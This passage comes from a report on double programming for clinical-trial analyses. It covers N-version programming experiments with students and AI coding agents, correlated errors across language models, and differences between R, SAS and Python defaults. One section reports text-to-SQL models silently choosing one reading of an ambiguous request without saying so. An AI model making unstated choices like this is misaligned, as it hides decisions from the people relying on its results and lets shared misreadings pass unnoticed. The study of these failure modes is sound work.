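However, the favourable figures depend on the entry test. Each program had passed 200 cases with known answers, which removed any fault that affected many inputs and left only faults in rare special cases. A trial programmer has no such answers to test against, so a misread rule that affects every placebo patient can still be present when the results are compared. Such errors seem to be common before an entry test, since 13 of the 34 Hong Kong versions had the same type of error in setting the display mode.

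A trial analysis also runs on one set of data instead of a million cases. A fault that would affect one patient in 10,000 will probably cause no harm and go unnoticed in a trial of 300, but it will still be there if someone reuses the code for a larger trial.

The 2.5% overlap is probably too low an estimate for clinical trials. The control problems had one right answer for each input, and Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from their specification, which an earlier experiment had tested. A trial's specification is new and often open to interpretation. The students were also separated more strictly than many trial programmers are, since they could not look at another version's output.

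## Experiments with AI programmers

Researchers can use AI models to produce dozens of versions of a program without recruiting students. An early project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), had a language model rewrite finished C functions in C or Go. A proof tool discarded every rewrite that it could not show to behave exactly like the original. From 30 functions, the team obtained 234 proven equivalents, which it used to protect programs against bugs in the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. Because each rewrite had to behave exactly like the original, the method preserves any mistake in the original function. For the same reason, a trial team cannot check its SAS production program by having a model translate it into R.

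### Sixty-nine agents and the 1986 specification

Javier Ron and two members of that team then studied versions written separately from a specification. Their paper, published in June 2026, repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Each agent combined a language model with an agent tool, the software through which the model writes files, runs programs and corrects its own code. The five tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models in total, and each model wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which made 69 configurations.

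Every agent received the original specification word for word, fifteen worked cases, a function for comparing rounded numbers and a short description of what to deliver. The prompt did not suggest an algorithm. As in 1986, each version then had to pass 200 random cases, and 48 of the 69 did. Among the 21 failures, 12 agents did not deliver the program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong result.

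Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on one million random cases and scored them against their own reference program. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, compared with six of the 27 student versions. The 48 versions failed on an average of 387 cases each, while the student versions averaged 700. One version failed on 10,469 cases, more than half of all the failures among the 48.

Two or more versions again failed together more often than independence predicts, in 429 cases compared with 115 expected (z = 29.2). The excess was larger within each language, with 419 cases in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, compared with 24, 5 and 3 expected. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) recalculates the per-language figures as 424 to 426 coincident failures, with 6 to 57 expected, and doesn't explain the difference. The excess is far beyond chance in both calculations.

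The figure 419 recurs because versions in all three languages failed on the same cases. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 cases. Sixteen of these versions (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) failed on no other cases, and the other two had further failures. Two more versions both failed on ten other cases, and one version failed alone. This is a reconstruction, since Ron and colleagues do not describe the pattern in these terms, but it reproduces their count of coincident failures, their pairwise comparisons and their voting results.

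### One geometric mistake

Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is met when three radar echoes, a set number of positions apart, are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 includes the same test and adds another with a second radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points and compare its radius with the limit. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points.

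If all of a triangle's angles are below 90 degrees, the smallest circle enclosing its three corners is the circle that passes through them. If one angle is above 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter and the third point inside it, and the circle through all three points is larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, and the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the limit is 2.2, the points fit, but a version with the mistake outputs that they do not.

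The mistake can be noticed only when the limit falls between the two radii and the rest of the program is right. If the mistake accounts for the 419 shared cases, a screen of 200 random cases would catch it about 8% of the time.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits conditions 3 and 10, which don't say which of two angles to measure. Both angles give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but not under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers, much like the cosines in the student programs. The explanation fits the circle condition less well, because that condition is clear enough and the agents used the wrong formula for it. To prevent that error, the specification would have had to prescribe the method.

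### Two agent versions as production and validation programs

If a team picked two of the 48 versions at random, one as its production program and the other as its validation program, then on the pattern above the production program would fail on an average of 387 cases in a million, and the validation program would fail on 57 of the same cases, or 15%. Comparing the outputs would expose at least 85% of the production program's failures, against at least 97% for the students. The 85% depends heavily on the version with 10,469 failures, hardly any of which coincide with another version's. Without that version, the minimum would be considerably lower.

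If the production program contains the circle mistake, the odds are worse than these averages. Seventeen of the other 47 versions fail on the same 419 cases, so there is a 36% chance that the validation program does too. The comparison could then pass all 419 cases.

Majority voting helped less than it had with the students. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of versions and took the majority answer of each, which cut the average number of failures by about a factor of three, from 387 to 131. Of these trios, 11,844 never failed. Comparing two versions would let through at most 57 wrong results in a million, but the team would have at least 660 discrepancies to investigate.

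Twenty-one versions had failures, and in 121 of the 210 pairs of these versions, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Such complete overlap was rare among the student programs. When two versions fail on the same inputs, repeating the comparison after each repair cannot expose a shared fault, because neither version is ever right where the other is wrong.

The number of shared failures is an upper limit on the number of matching errors, because a matching error can occur only where both versions fail. The true number may be lower, because the pairwise comparison uses only pass or fail. If one version were wrong on condition 9 and the other on condition 14, both would fail, but comparing all 241 results would show a discrepancy. For the circle mistake, the true number is probably close to the limit, because two wrong true-or-false results always agree.

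A different agent tool or programming language reduced the overlap only slightly:

| The two versions | Pairs in which both had failures | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent tool | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent tools | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

If the count includes pairs in which one version never failed, 15% of same-tool pairs and 10% of different-tool pairs had identical failures.

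These results come from a single geometry-heavy problem whose specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training. Each configuration produced only one version, and a second run might have given different counts. None of the 11 admitted versions from Codex failed, but because each model ran in only one tool, the data cannot separate the effects of the tool, its models and chance.

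### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many small problems instead of one large one. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too easy or too hard for the models or had short solutions, which left 224. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust under three prompts: one only stated the task, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for an unconventional solution. With five attempts at each combination, this comes to about 200,000 programs.

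Each program first had to pass three basic tests, and 41% did not. The rest faced ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem, such as the largest permitted input. About two-thirds of those programs passed every test.

For each pair of programs with failures, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed and compared the count with the number expected if failures were independent. If each program fails three of the ten ordinary tests, the expected number is 0.9. On average, the count was 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number, or about 2.3 shared failures out of a possible three in this example. For edge cases the average was 3.39 standard deviations. The expected number is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, so part of the excess comes from unequal difficulty (the Eckhardt-Lee effect). That would make no difference to a trial team, because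 shared failures weaken its comparison of two programs in the same way whatever their cause.

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes. They calculated how much a vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and then what fraction of this gain the real programs achieved. If independence would raise reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 and the vote raises it only to 0.84, the fraction is 0.4. For their programs it was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. Reliability itself went from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 and 0.91. (The 0.88 is an average over problems, which may be why it exceeds the two-thirds of programs that passed every test.)

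### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The fraction of the gain depended mostly on whether the versions came from different models. The table shows this fraction for groups that share a model, a language or a prompt, and for mixed groups.

| What the versions share or vary | Three versions, all the same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, all the same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
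| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All twelve models did better when their programs were grouped with other models' programs than with more of their own. Adding versions from the same model did not help, as the fraction fell from 0.27 to 0.24. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. For a team that wants an AI validation program, using a second model is therefore more useful than using a second programming language or rewording the prompt, although the average mixed group still misses more than half of the possible gain.

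Some combinations were much better than the average. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash together achieved 0.59 of the gain with three versions and 0.69 with five, and their shared failures were only 0.80 standard deviations above the level expected if they had failed independently. Pairs of weak models tended to fail on the same tests. Five versions from one such pair, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, were less reliable than a single program.

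No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its best combination. This is a good argument against voting, since weak programs can outvote a strong one. It is less convincing against double programming, in which nobody adopts the weaker program's answer automatically, though the team does spend time on the discrepancies that program causes.

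Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. These programs inferred how values on a grid were connected from overall quantities such as the grid's size, rather than from the layout. The researchers regard such variety as an illusion of diversity, but it would help a trial team, because two programs that share a flaw still produce discrepancies when it affects them differently.

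On another problem, 254 programs, 209 of them from four models, ran out of time on the same large inputs. These count as shared failures, but a validation program that never finishes produces no result that could match another program's. The overlap in this experiment is therefore also an upper limit on matching errors, and a loose one for programs that crash or time out.

The models were small or already old by mid-2026, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest systems partly because of cost. Stronger models had more distinctive failures, so pairs of current models might share fewer failures. However, the researchers consider contest problems a best case for independence because they have precise wording and a single right answer. Like the students' entry test, the three basic tests removed many faulty programs that a trial team would have to catch by comparing outputs. Nobody has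 reported how often those discarded programs agreed with one another.

Older evidence supports the value of using a different model. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) tested ten small models on repairing 525 bugs in Java projects. The best model repaired 112, and the ten between them repaired 205. To pick out the right repairs, the researchers chose, for each bug, the ten candidates whose code most resembled the others. In the full pool this solved only 22 to 25 bugs, while taking each model's first attempt solved 97.

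They call this a "popularity trap", in which models converge on the same wrong code. The result is weaker evidence about double programming than it looks. A bug counted as solved if any of the ten selected candidates worked, so choosing ten near-identical ones amounted to a single guess and would do badly even if the most common repair were usually right. The experiment also compared pieces of code, whereas double programming compares results.

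### Code for data analysis

The contest problems and the launch program had a defined correct answer before anyone wrote code, but an analyst often has to decide which records to include and how to combine them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), six models from three providers analysed the same data under the same instructions. Results differed between models, and even between runs of one model with identical settings. Some programs left out files, and some read years differently. The paper recommends running any such analysis with models from at least two providers.

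Repeated runs of a model can agree and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three models on naming the genes that passed a statistical threshold. Each model gave nearly the same list every time, yet some lists had no gene in common with the result from DESeq2, a standard package for such analysis. The researchers scored gene lists, not programs, so the finding bears only indirectly on double programming.

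Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested two recent models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and the smaller Luna) on requests that leave one step of a calculation open. The models answered in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request asked for the average rental price per day of a group of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices, and only two mentioned the choice. A trial specification that asks for the average number of adverse events per month leaves the same choice open, because the programmer can average the patients' rates or divide all events by all months.

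Xu and colleagues built 204 sets of three requests, in which one request was ambiguous and the other two each spelled out one of its readings. The models were right 80% to 98% of the time on the explicit requests. On the ambiguous ones, they usually gave only one reading, even where they could compute both. If two models take the same reading without saying so and the statistician meant the other, both will make the same error.

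Such agreement is likely because the models tend to make the same choices. In 61 of the sets, the open choice was how to handle ties (for example, whether a list of the ten highest values should include everyone tied for tenth place) or whether to count records or people. Of each model's answers that fitted one of the two readings, between 76% and 91% ignored ties or counted records, which is the convention in two widely used SQL benchmarks.

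The habit depends on the wording, however. On questions from one of these benchmarks, the answers matched the opposite reading more often (90 answers to 37), and on 17 questions all four models departed from the official answer in the same way. One of these asked how many patients with a normal liver enzyme level were male. The official answer was 1,924, the number of laboratory records, while every model answered 45, the number of patients. Most analysts would want the 45, so models can also agree because they chose the sensible reading. But a team that compared any two of the four models would see no discrepancy on these 17 questions and would not learn that the wording was unclear.

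Running the same model more times seldom reveals the choice between readings. Xu and colleagues took five answers from each model on 55 of the sets, and both readings appeared in at most 14 sets for any model. A prompt that asked for open assumptions and alternatives worked better, at least with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gave both readings in a single answer for 34 of the 55 sets. A trial team could ask each agent to list its assumptions and compare the lists along with the outputs.

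A more exact specification helps more. On 100 benchmark questions in their original wording, the four models were right 49% to 74% of the time. With a description of every step, including filters, missing values and ties, they were right 96% to 100% of the time. Such a description is close to a program in plain words, and someone has to write it correctly for each variable. The requests in this experiment were ambiguous by design, so the results do not show how often a real trial specification leaves a choice open.

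Another idea is to give the second programmer a different problem with a related answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) proves that agreement between solutions to a problem and a transformed version of it is stronger evidence of correctness than agreement between repeated solutions to the same problem. In a trial, one agent might count the patients who had an adverse event and the other those who had none, and the counts should add up to the number of treated patients. The proof assumes that a model's errors do not carry over to the transformed problem. This is plausible for a slip in the code, but if both agents wrongly exclude placebo patients from the treated group, those patients will be missing from both counts and the total will still add up.

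## How often different models give the same wrong answer

The coding experiments mostly counted inputs on which two programs both failed, without checking whether the wrong outputs were the same. Multiple-choice questions make that check easy, because every wrong answer is one of a few options. Results on these questions therefore give an estimate of s, the share of joint failures in which both sides give the same wrong value. The earlier example of a trial with 100 derived variables used an invented value of 80% for s.

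### Agreement when both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. For example, if both models are wrong on 20 out of 100 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20, their agreement rate is 60%. Questions that either model got right are excluded, so two models do not score higher merely for being accurate.

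The answers came from two public leaderboards. Helm, from Stanford University, had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The last three rows of the table show how much each characteristic added to the agreement rate in a regression.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
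| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong options were picked at random | 33% | 13% |
| Both models from the same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Both models on the same base architecture | not known | +8 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

On Helm, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they had the same developer. Two strong models from different companies therefore agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. This is hard to explain, because Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models. A trial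 team that used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

The value of a comparison also depends on how often both models are wrong. On both leaderboards, an average pair of models from different developers gave the same wrong answer on 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Together with the agreement rates, this implies that if the two models are equally accurate, when one is wrong the other gives the same wrong answer about 34% of the time on Helm and 30% on Hugging Face. Comparing their answers would therefore expose roughly two-thirds of the errors. The share was at least 85% for the AI versions of the missile program and at least 97% for the student versions, but those programs had passed an entry test. The average model here was wrong on about 29% of the Helm questions and 54% of the Hugging Face questions.

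### Similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count agreement on all questions and subtract what accuracy alone would produce:

> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. They pick the same wrong option in a third of the latter cases, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is 0.28. A similarity of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model torn between two options partly agrees with a model that picks either.)

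Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used the measure to compare each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. A measure of the distance between models' answers that does not adjust for accuracy showed no clear trend.

The chance calculation assumes that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option. If every wrong answer in the example fell on the same option, chance agreement would be 68% and the similarity would drop to 0.22. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replaced this assumption with data from 38 models on ten benchmarks, some with numerical answers. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question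 match. After this adjustment, agreement was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Popular wrong options therefore explain some but not all of the overlap. The adjustment uses each model's overall error rate, so part of the remaining agreement may come from questions that are hard for every model.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose model pairs with fewer shared errors. They had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts. Excess agreement on the benchmarks was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning alone did not predict shared errors. A trial team could run such a test before choosing its second model, although nobody has shown that it works for code.

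### Errors in forecasts and estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 after excluding 154 events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

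The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. If two forecasters each named a random number between 0.3 and 0.7 without reading the questions, and half of the events happened, their errors would correlate at about 0.95, since both would be too high whenever the answer was no and too low whenever it was yes. Spiro compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier literature, not from these questions. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

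Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities and measured each error in powers of ten. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between two answers from different models. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after this shared tendency was removed.

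A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

> effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Thirty answers from one of these models count as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models count as about 1.65. Spiro's three forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3.

These numbers matter for averaging, but they overstate the risk for double programming. If the true value is 1,000 and two models estimate 20,000 and 50,000, their errors are similar in direction and size, but comparing the estimates would still show a discrepancy.

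### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm, because it seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, rather than the share of pairs that agreed. If eight of ten failing models choose B and two choose C, the first measure is 80% and the second is 64%.

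A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average of 74.6%, so the results support a weaker claim than Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help. Choosing the best model in advance also requires questions with known answers, which a trial team does not have for its own analysis.

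On all but five questions, at least one model was right, so a team that compared all 15 models' answers instead of counting votes would miss at most five shared errors. However, the models were unanimously right on only 95 questions, and the team would have to investigate at least 205 of the others.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Attractive wrong options are the best-tested explanation, but the adjustment by Tieman and Markou suggests that they account for only part of the agreement. Question layout may also contribute. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when the options were reordered. This pattern depended on one very small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement among strong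 models.

Some shared errors come from faulty questions. One of the Colombian answer options reads "thirty percent (10%)", and other questions depended on documents that the models did not receive. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, and removing these barely changed the shared error. But their models answered only 12% to 34% of the questions correctly, so genuine errors far outnumbered faulty questions. Faulty questions could have a large effect on the results for accurate models. If 20 of 1,000 official answers are wrong, two models that always answer correctly will be marked wrong on exactly those 20 and, when each question has one true answer, will agree every time. Faulty questions may therefore explain part of the rise in agreement as models become more accurate. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues rule this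 out.

There is some evidence that similar tuning makes models' mistakes more alike. After the initial training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, often on similar examples. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 with Llama and Mistral models of similar size and accuracy. The similarity was 0.02 to 0.04 before this further training and 0.16 to 0.17 after it. They also tested a Falcon model with a different architecture, Mamba. After tuning, its similarity with the Llama and Mistral models was only 0.06 to 0.07, less than half that of the ordinary Falcon model. Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning, but its role remains unclear because they tested only one Mamba model.

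Shared training data is the most common explanation and the least tested. Spiro lists it alongside similar tuning and architecture but does not try to separate their effects. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train otherwise identical models on different data. The indirect evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same developer, but Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a difference between models of the same family and others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. If training data is the cause, most of the relevant data must be common to the whole industry.

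A human second programmer could also share some of the models' errors, because the models' training data contain human beliefs. In Spiro's study, people's forecasts from before the release of ChatGPT were too high on much the same topics as the models' forecasts (correlation 0.87). The comparison covers only five topics, so the match could be chance, and it disappeared in later forecasts.

### From multiple-choice questions to analysis code

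Agreement rates from four-option questions greatly overestimate how often unrelated slips in analysis code produce the same wrong number, which almost never happens. Misreadings of a specification are closer to multiple-choice questions, because usually only a few are plausible. Suppose a specification defines a patient's baseline blood pressure as the last measurement before treatment, and some patients had a measurement on the day of their first dose with no time recorded. A program could use that measurement or the previous one. If the statistician wanted the previous one and both programs use the same-day value, they will produce the same wrong baseline for every such patient.

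The leaderboards cannot show how often each kind of error occurs in analysis code. The models chose from options that included the wrong answers, whereas a programmer has to arrive at a misreading unaided. The models also had no data to inspect, while an agent can run its program and notice, for example, that half of the patients have no baseline values. A single misreading in code can also make hundreds of values wrong, so a rate per question does not translate into a rate per value.

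The two bodies of evidence also conflict on whether models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that they do, but in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 224 contest problems, the stronger models failed in more distinct ways. The conflict may arise partly because the studies count different things. A test that both programs fail counts as a shared failure even if their wrong outputs differ, while the agreement rate leaves out every question that only one model got wrong. When Kim and colleagues included those questions, the extra agreement between two accurate models shrank from 14 points to 8 on Helm and from 5 points to 2 on Hugging Face. Accurate models still agreed more, so the difference in counting does not fully explain the conflict.

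The contest problems are closer to trial programming because the models wrote programs, but the problems came with precise instructions. The knowledge questions may be the better guide where a trial specification is open to interpretation. The SQL experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this, since four recent models tended to choose the same interpretation. Replacing both models with stronger ones should reduce slips, but it may not reduce the misreadings that both programs share.

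## Side-by-side tests of the same method in R, SAS and Python

Two programs can disagree even when neither programmer has made a mistake. Every statistical package has default settings for details that a specification may leave out, and these defaults differ between SAS, R and Python. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are enough to show this. The table gives the result of each language's standard function with no options set. (NumPy and pandas are Python packages for calculations and for data tables.)

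| Calculation | SAS | R | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile of 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 (NumPy) |
| Standard deviation of 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.12 (NumPy), 1.29 (pandas) |
| 2.5 rounded to a whole number | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Any number between 1 and 2 has a quarter of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 below it, so more than one first quartile is valid. By default, SAS takes the midpoint of the first two values, 1.5. R and NumPy go a quarter of the way from the first position to the last, which gives 1.75. In 1996 Hyndman and Fan listed nine definitions in common use, and SAS's procedures support five of them, according to a SAS company blog post (2021). Both defaults give the same median, so two tables can match on every median and differ on the quartiles.

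The default percentiles in R and SAS can differ widely for small or uneven datasets. CAMIS's *Deriving Quantiles or Percentiles in R vs SAS* uses ten values with a jump from 40 to 150, for which the 40th percentile is 95 in SAS and 106 in R. Setting type=2 in R's quantile function reproduces the SAS default. PROC UNIVARIATE, the usual SAS procedure, has no option for R's default, but the 2021 post includes a function that calculates it.

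NumPy's standard deviation is smaller because NumPy divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values. The other packages divide by one less, the usual formula for a sample. With 300 patients the difference is 0.2%, enough to change 10.00 to 9.98 in a table. Setting ddof=1 in NumPy removes the difference.

By default, SAS rounds halves away from zero, while R and Python round them to the nearest even number, which avoids inflating the results on average. If 5 of 40 patients have headaches, the proportion is 12.5%, which the table shows as 13% in SAS and 12% in R or Python. Each language also has functions for the other rule, which pharmaverse (2023) lists in pairs. Even under the same rule, a few values may differ, because computers store most decimals approximately. In R, 0.15 can round to 0.1 or 0.2, depending on whether the stored number is slightly below or above 0.15.

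CAMIS (Comparing Analysis Method Implementations in Software) is a joint project of PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical trial data, and PSI, a statisticians' society. Contributors run the same method in different software and explain any discrepancies on a public website. Most of the comparisons are between R and SAS. Because contributors choose the methods and datasets, the site shows which results can differ but not how often they differ in real trials.

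### Tied event times in Cox regression

Cox regression compares how quickly an event such as death happens in two groups. Its main result is the hazard ratio, which is 0.5 if patients in one group die at half the rate of patients in the other. At each death, the calculation compares the patient who died with everyone still at risk. If two patients die on the same day and the order of their deaths is unknown, it is unclear which one was still at risk when the other died.

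Suppose four patients with equal risk are left and two of them die on the same day. Breslow's method counts all four as at risk for both deaths, which gives the pair of deaths a probability of 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Efron's method counts each of the two who died as half present for the second death, which leaves three at risk and gives 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12. SAS uses Breslow's method by default and R uses Efron's. In Python, statsmodels defaults to Breslow's and lifelines uses Efron's.

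According to CAMIS's *R vs SAS* page on survival methods, Breslow's method became the default in most software because it was the easiest to program. Developers added better options later but left the old default in place so that existing programs would keep giving the same results. Efron's method is more accurate when many event times are tied.

Differences between languages are usually small. In the CAMIS white paper *Key Considerations When Understanding Differences in Statistical Methodology Implementations Across Programming Languages*, Jen, Varney and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 500 heart-attack patients and got a hazard ratio of 0.583 in R and 0.584 in SAS. Setting `ties="breslow"` in R or `ties=efron` in SAS makes the results agree, because both programs then handle tied event times the same way.

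Small differences can remain after that, because both programs search for the best estimate step by step but stop under different rules. CAMIS's *Estimating and Testing Cause Specific Hazard Ratio Using R*, which covers patients who can have one of several kinds of event, changes two of R's defaults to match SAS. The results then agree to the fourth decimal place.

### Confidence intervals for survival curves

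A survival curve, usually a Kaplan-Meier curve, shows the share of patients who have not yet had the event at each point in time. R and SAS calculate the same curve but by default put different confidence intervals around it. With S as the estimated share and s as the standard error of its logarithm, the two 95% intervals are:

> R's default (log): S × exp(±1.96 × s)
>
> SAS's default (log-log): S raised to the power exp(±1.96 × s ÷ |ln S|)

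In the smaller of the two groups of heart-attack patients, 64.1% were alive after one year, and s is about 0.0849. The formulas then give 54.3% to 75.7% in R and 52.4% to 73.6% in SAS, as in the white paper's results:

| Result | R | SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after one year, smaller group | 64.1% (54.3 to 75.7) | 64.1% (52.4 to 73.6) |
| Median survival in years, smaller group | 2.37 (1.27 to 4.24) | 2.37 (1.15 to 3.77) |
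| Hazard ratio, all patients | 0.583 (0.421 to 0.806) | 0.584 (0.422 to 0.808) |

The upper limit for median survival differs by almost six months, and the difference can be larger in smaller samples. In *Kaplan Meier analysis*, on R's mailing list, a user named Paul reran a textbook example with 23 placebo patients and a median of 15 weeks. The interval was 12 to 35 weeks in R and 10 to 27 in SAS, probably because their defaults differ.

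Both intervals are valid. The log-log interval always stays between 0% and 100%, while the log interval can exceed 100%, where both programs cut it off. However, CAMIS cites simulations in which the log interval usually came closer than the log-log interval to containing the true value 95% of the time. Setting either conf.type="log-log" in R or conftype=log in SAS makes the intervals match.

R and SAS can still differ when both use the same interval type. In an example from CAMIS, five of ten patients die by day 87 and the other five are last seen alive between days 92 and 118. The survival curve therefore stays at exactly 50% from day 87. R reports a median survival of 102.5 days, halfway between days 87 and 118. SAS uses the first time at which survival falls below 50%, which never happens here, so it reports the median as not evaluable. For survival at day 120, two days after the last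 observation, R carries the 50% forward and SAS gives no estimate.

### Degrees of freedom in mixed models for repeated measures

Many trials measure the same outcome at several visits and analyse all the visits together in a mixed model for repeated measures, which accounts for the correlation between measurements from the same patient. To test a treatment effect, the software divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result, the t statistic, with a threshold that depends on the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom reflect how much independent information the data contain, and most such models have no exact formula for them.

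SAS's *The MIXED Procedure* documents several approximations for degrees of freedom. The default for repeated measures is the between-within method, which splits the degrees of freedom into one part for differences between patients and another for changes within them. If the program also specifies random effects, the default is the containment method. If the program leaves the correlations between visits unrestricted, as trial analyses often do, the between-within method gives every effect the between-patient degrees of freedom. The documentation suggests the Kenward-Roger method might be better in that case.

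R's mmrm package, written for trial analyses, uses Satterthwaite degrees of freedom by default. It also offers Kenward-Roger, which changes the standard errors as well. The between-within method may not match across the two programs, because mmrm implements it differently from SAS. Setting ddfm=satterthwaite in SAS is the simplest way to align them. The programmers must also choose the same reference group and reference visit, since the defaults differ.

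CAMIS's *R vs SAS MMRM* found that, when both programs used Satterthwaite's method, estimates from the R package mmrm were "virtually identical" to those from SAS in two datasets, one with 200 patients and four visits and one with 1,000 patients and ten visits. On the larger dataset, two other R packages, lme4 and glmmTMB, did not reach a stable solution. The lme4 estimates still nearly matched those from SAS, but the glmmTMB estimates did not. A validation programmer using glmmTMB could spend days looking for an error in a correct production program.

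The choice of method for the degrees of freedom matters most in small trials. At the 5% level, the t statistic must exceed 2.09 with 20 degrees of freedom and 1.97 with 200, so a result of 2.05 would be significant only with 200. With several hundred patients in each group, all the methods give nearly the same threshold.

### Sums of squares

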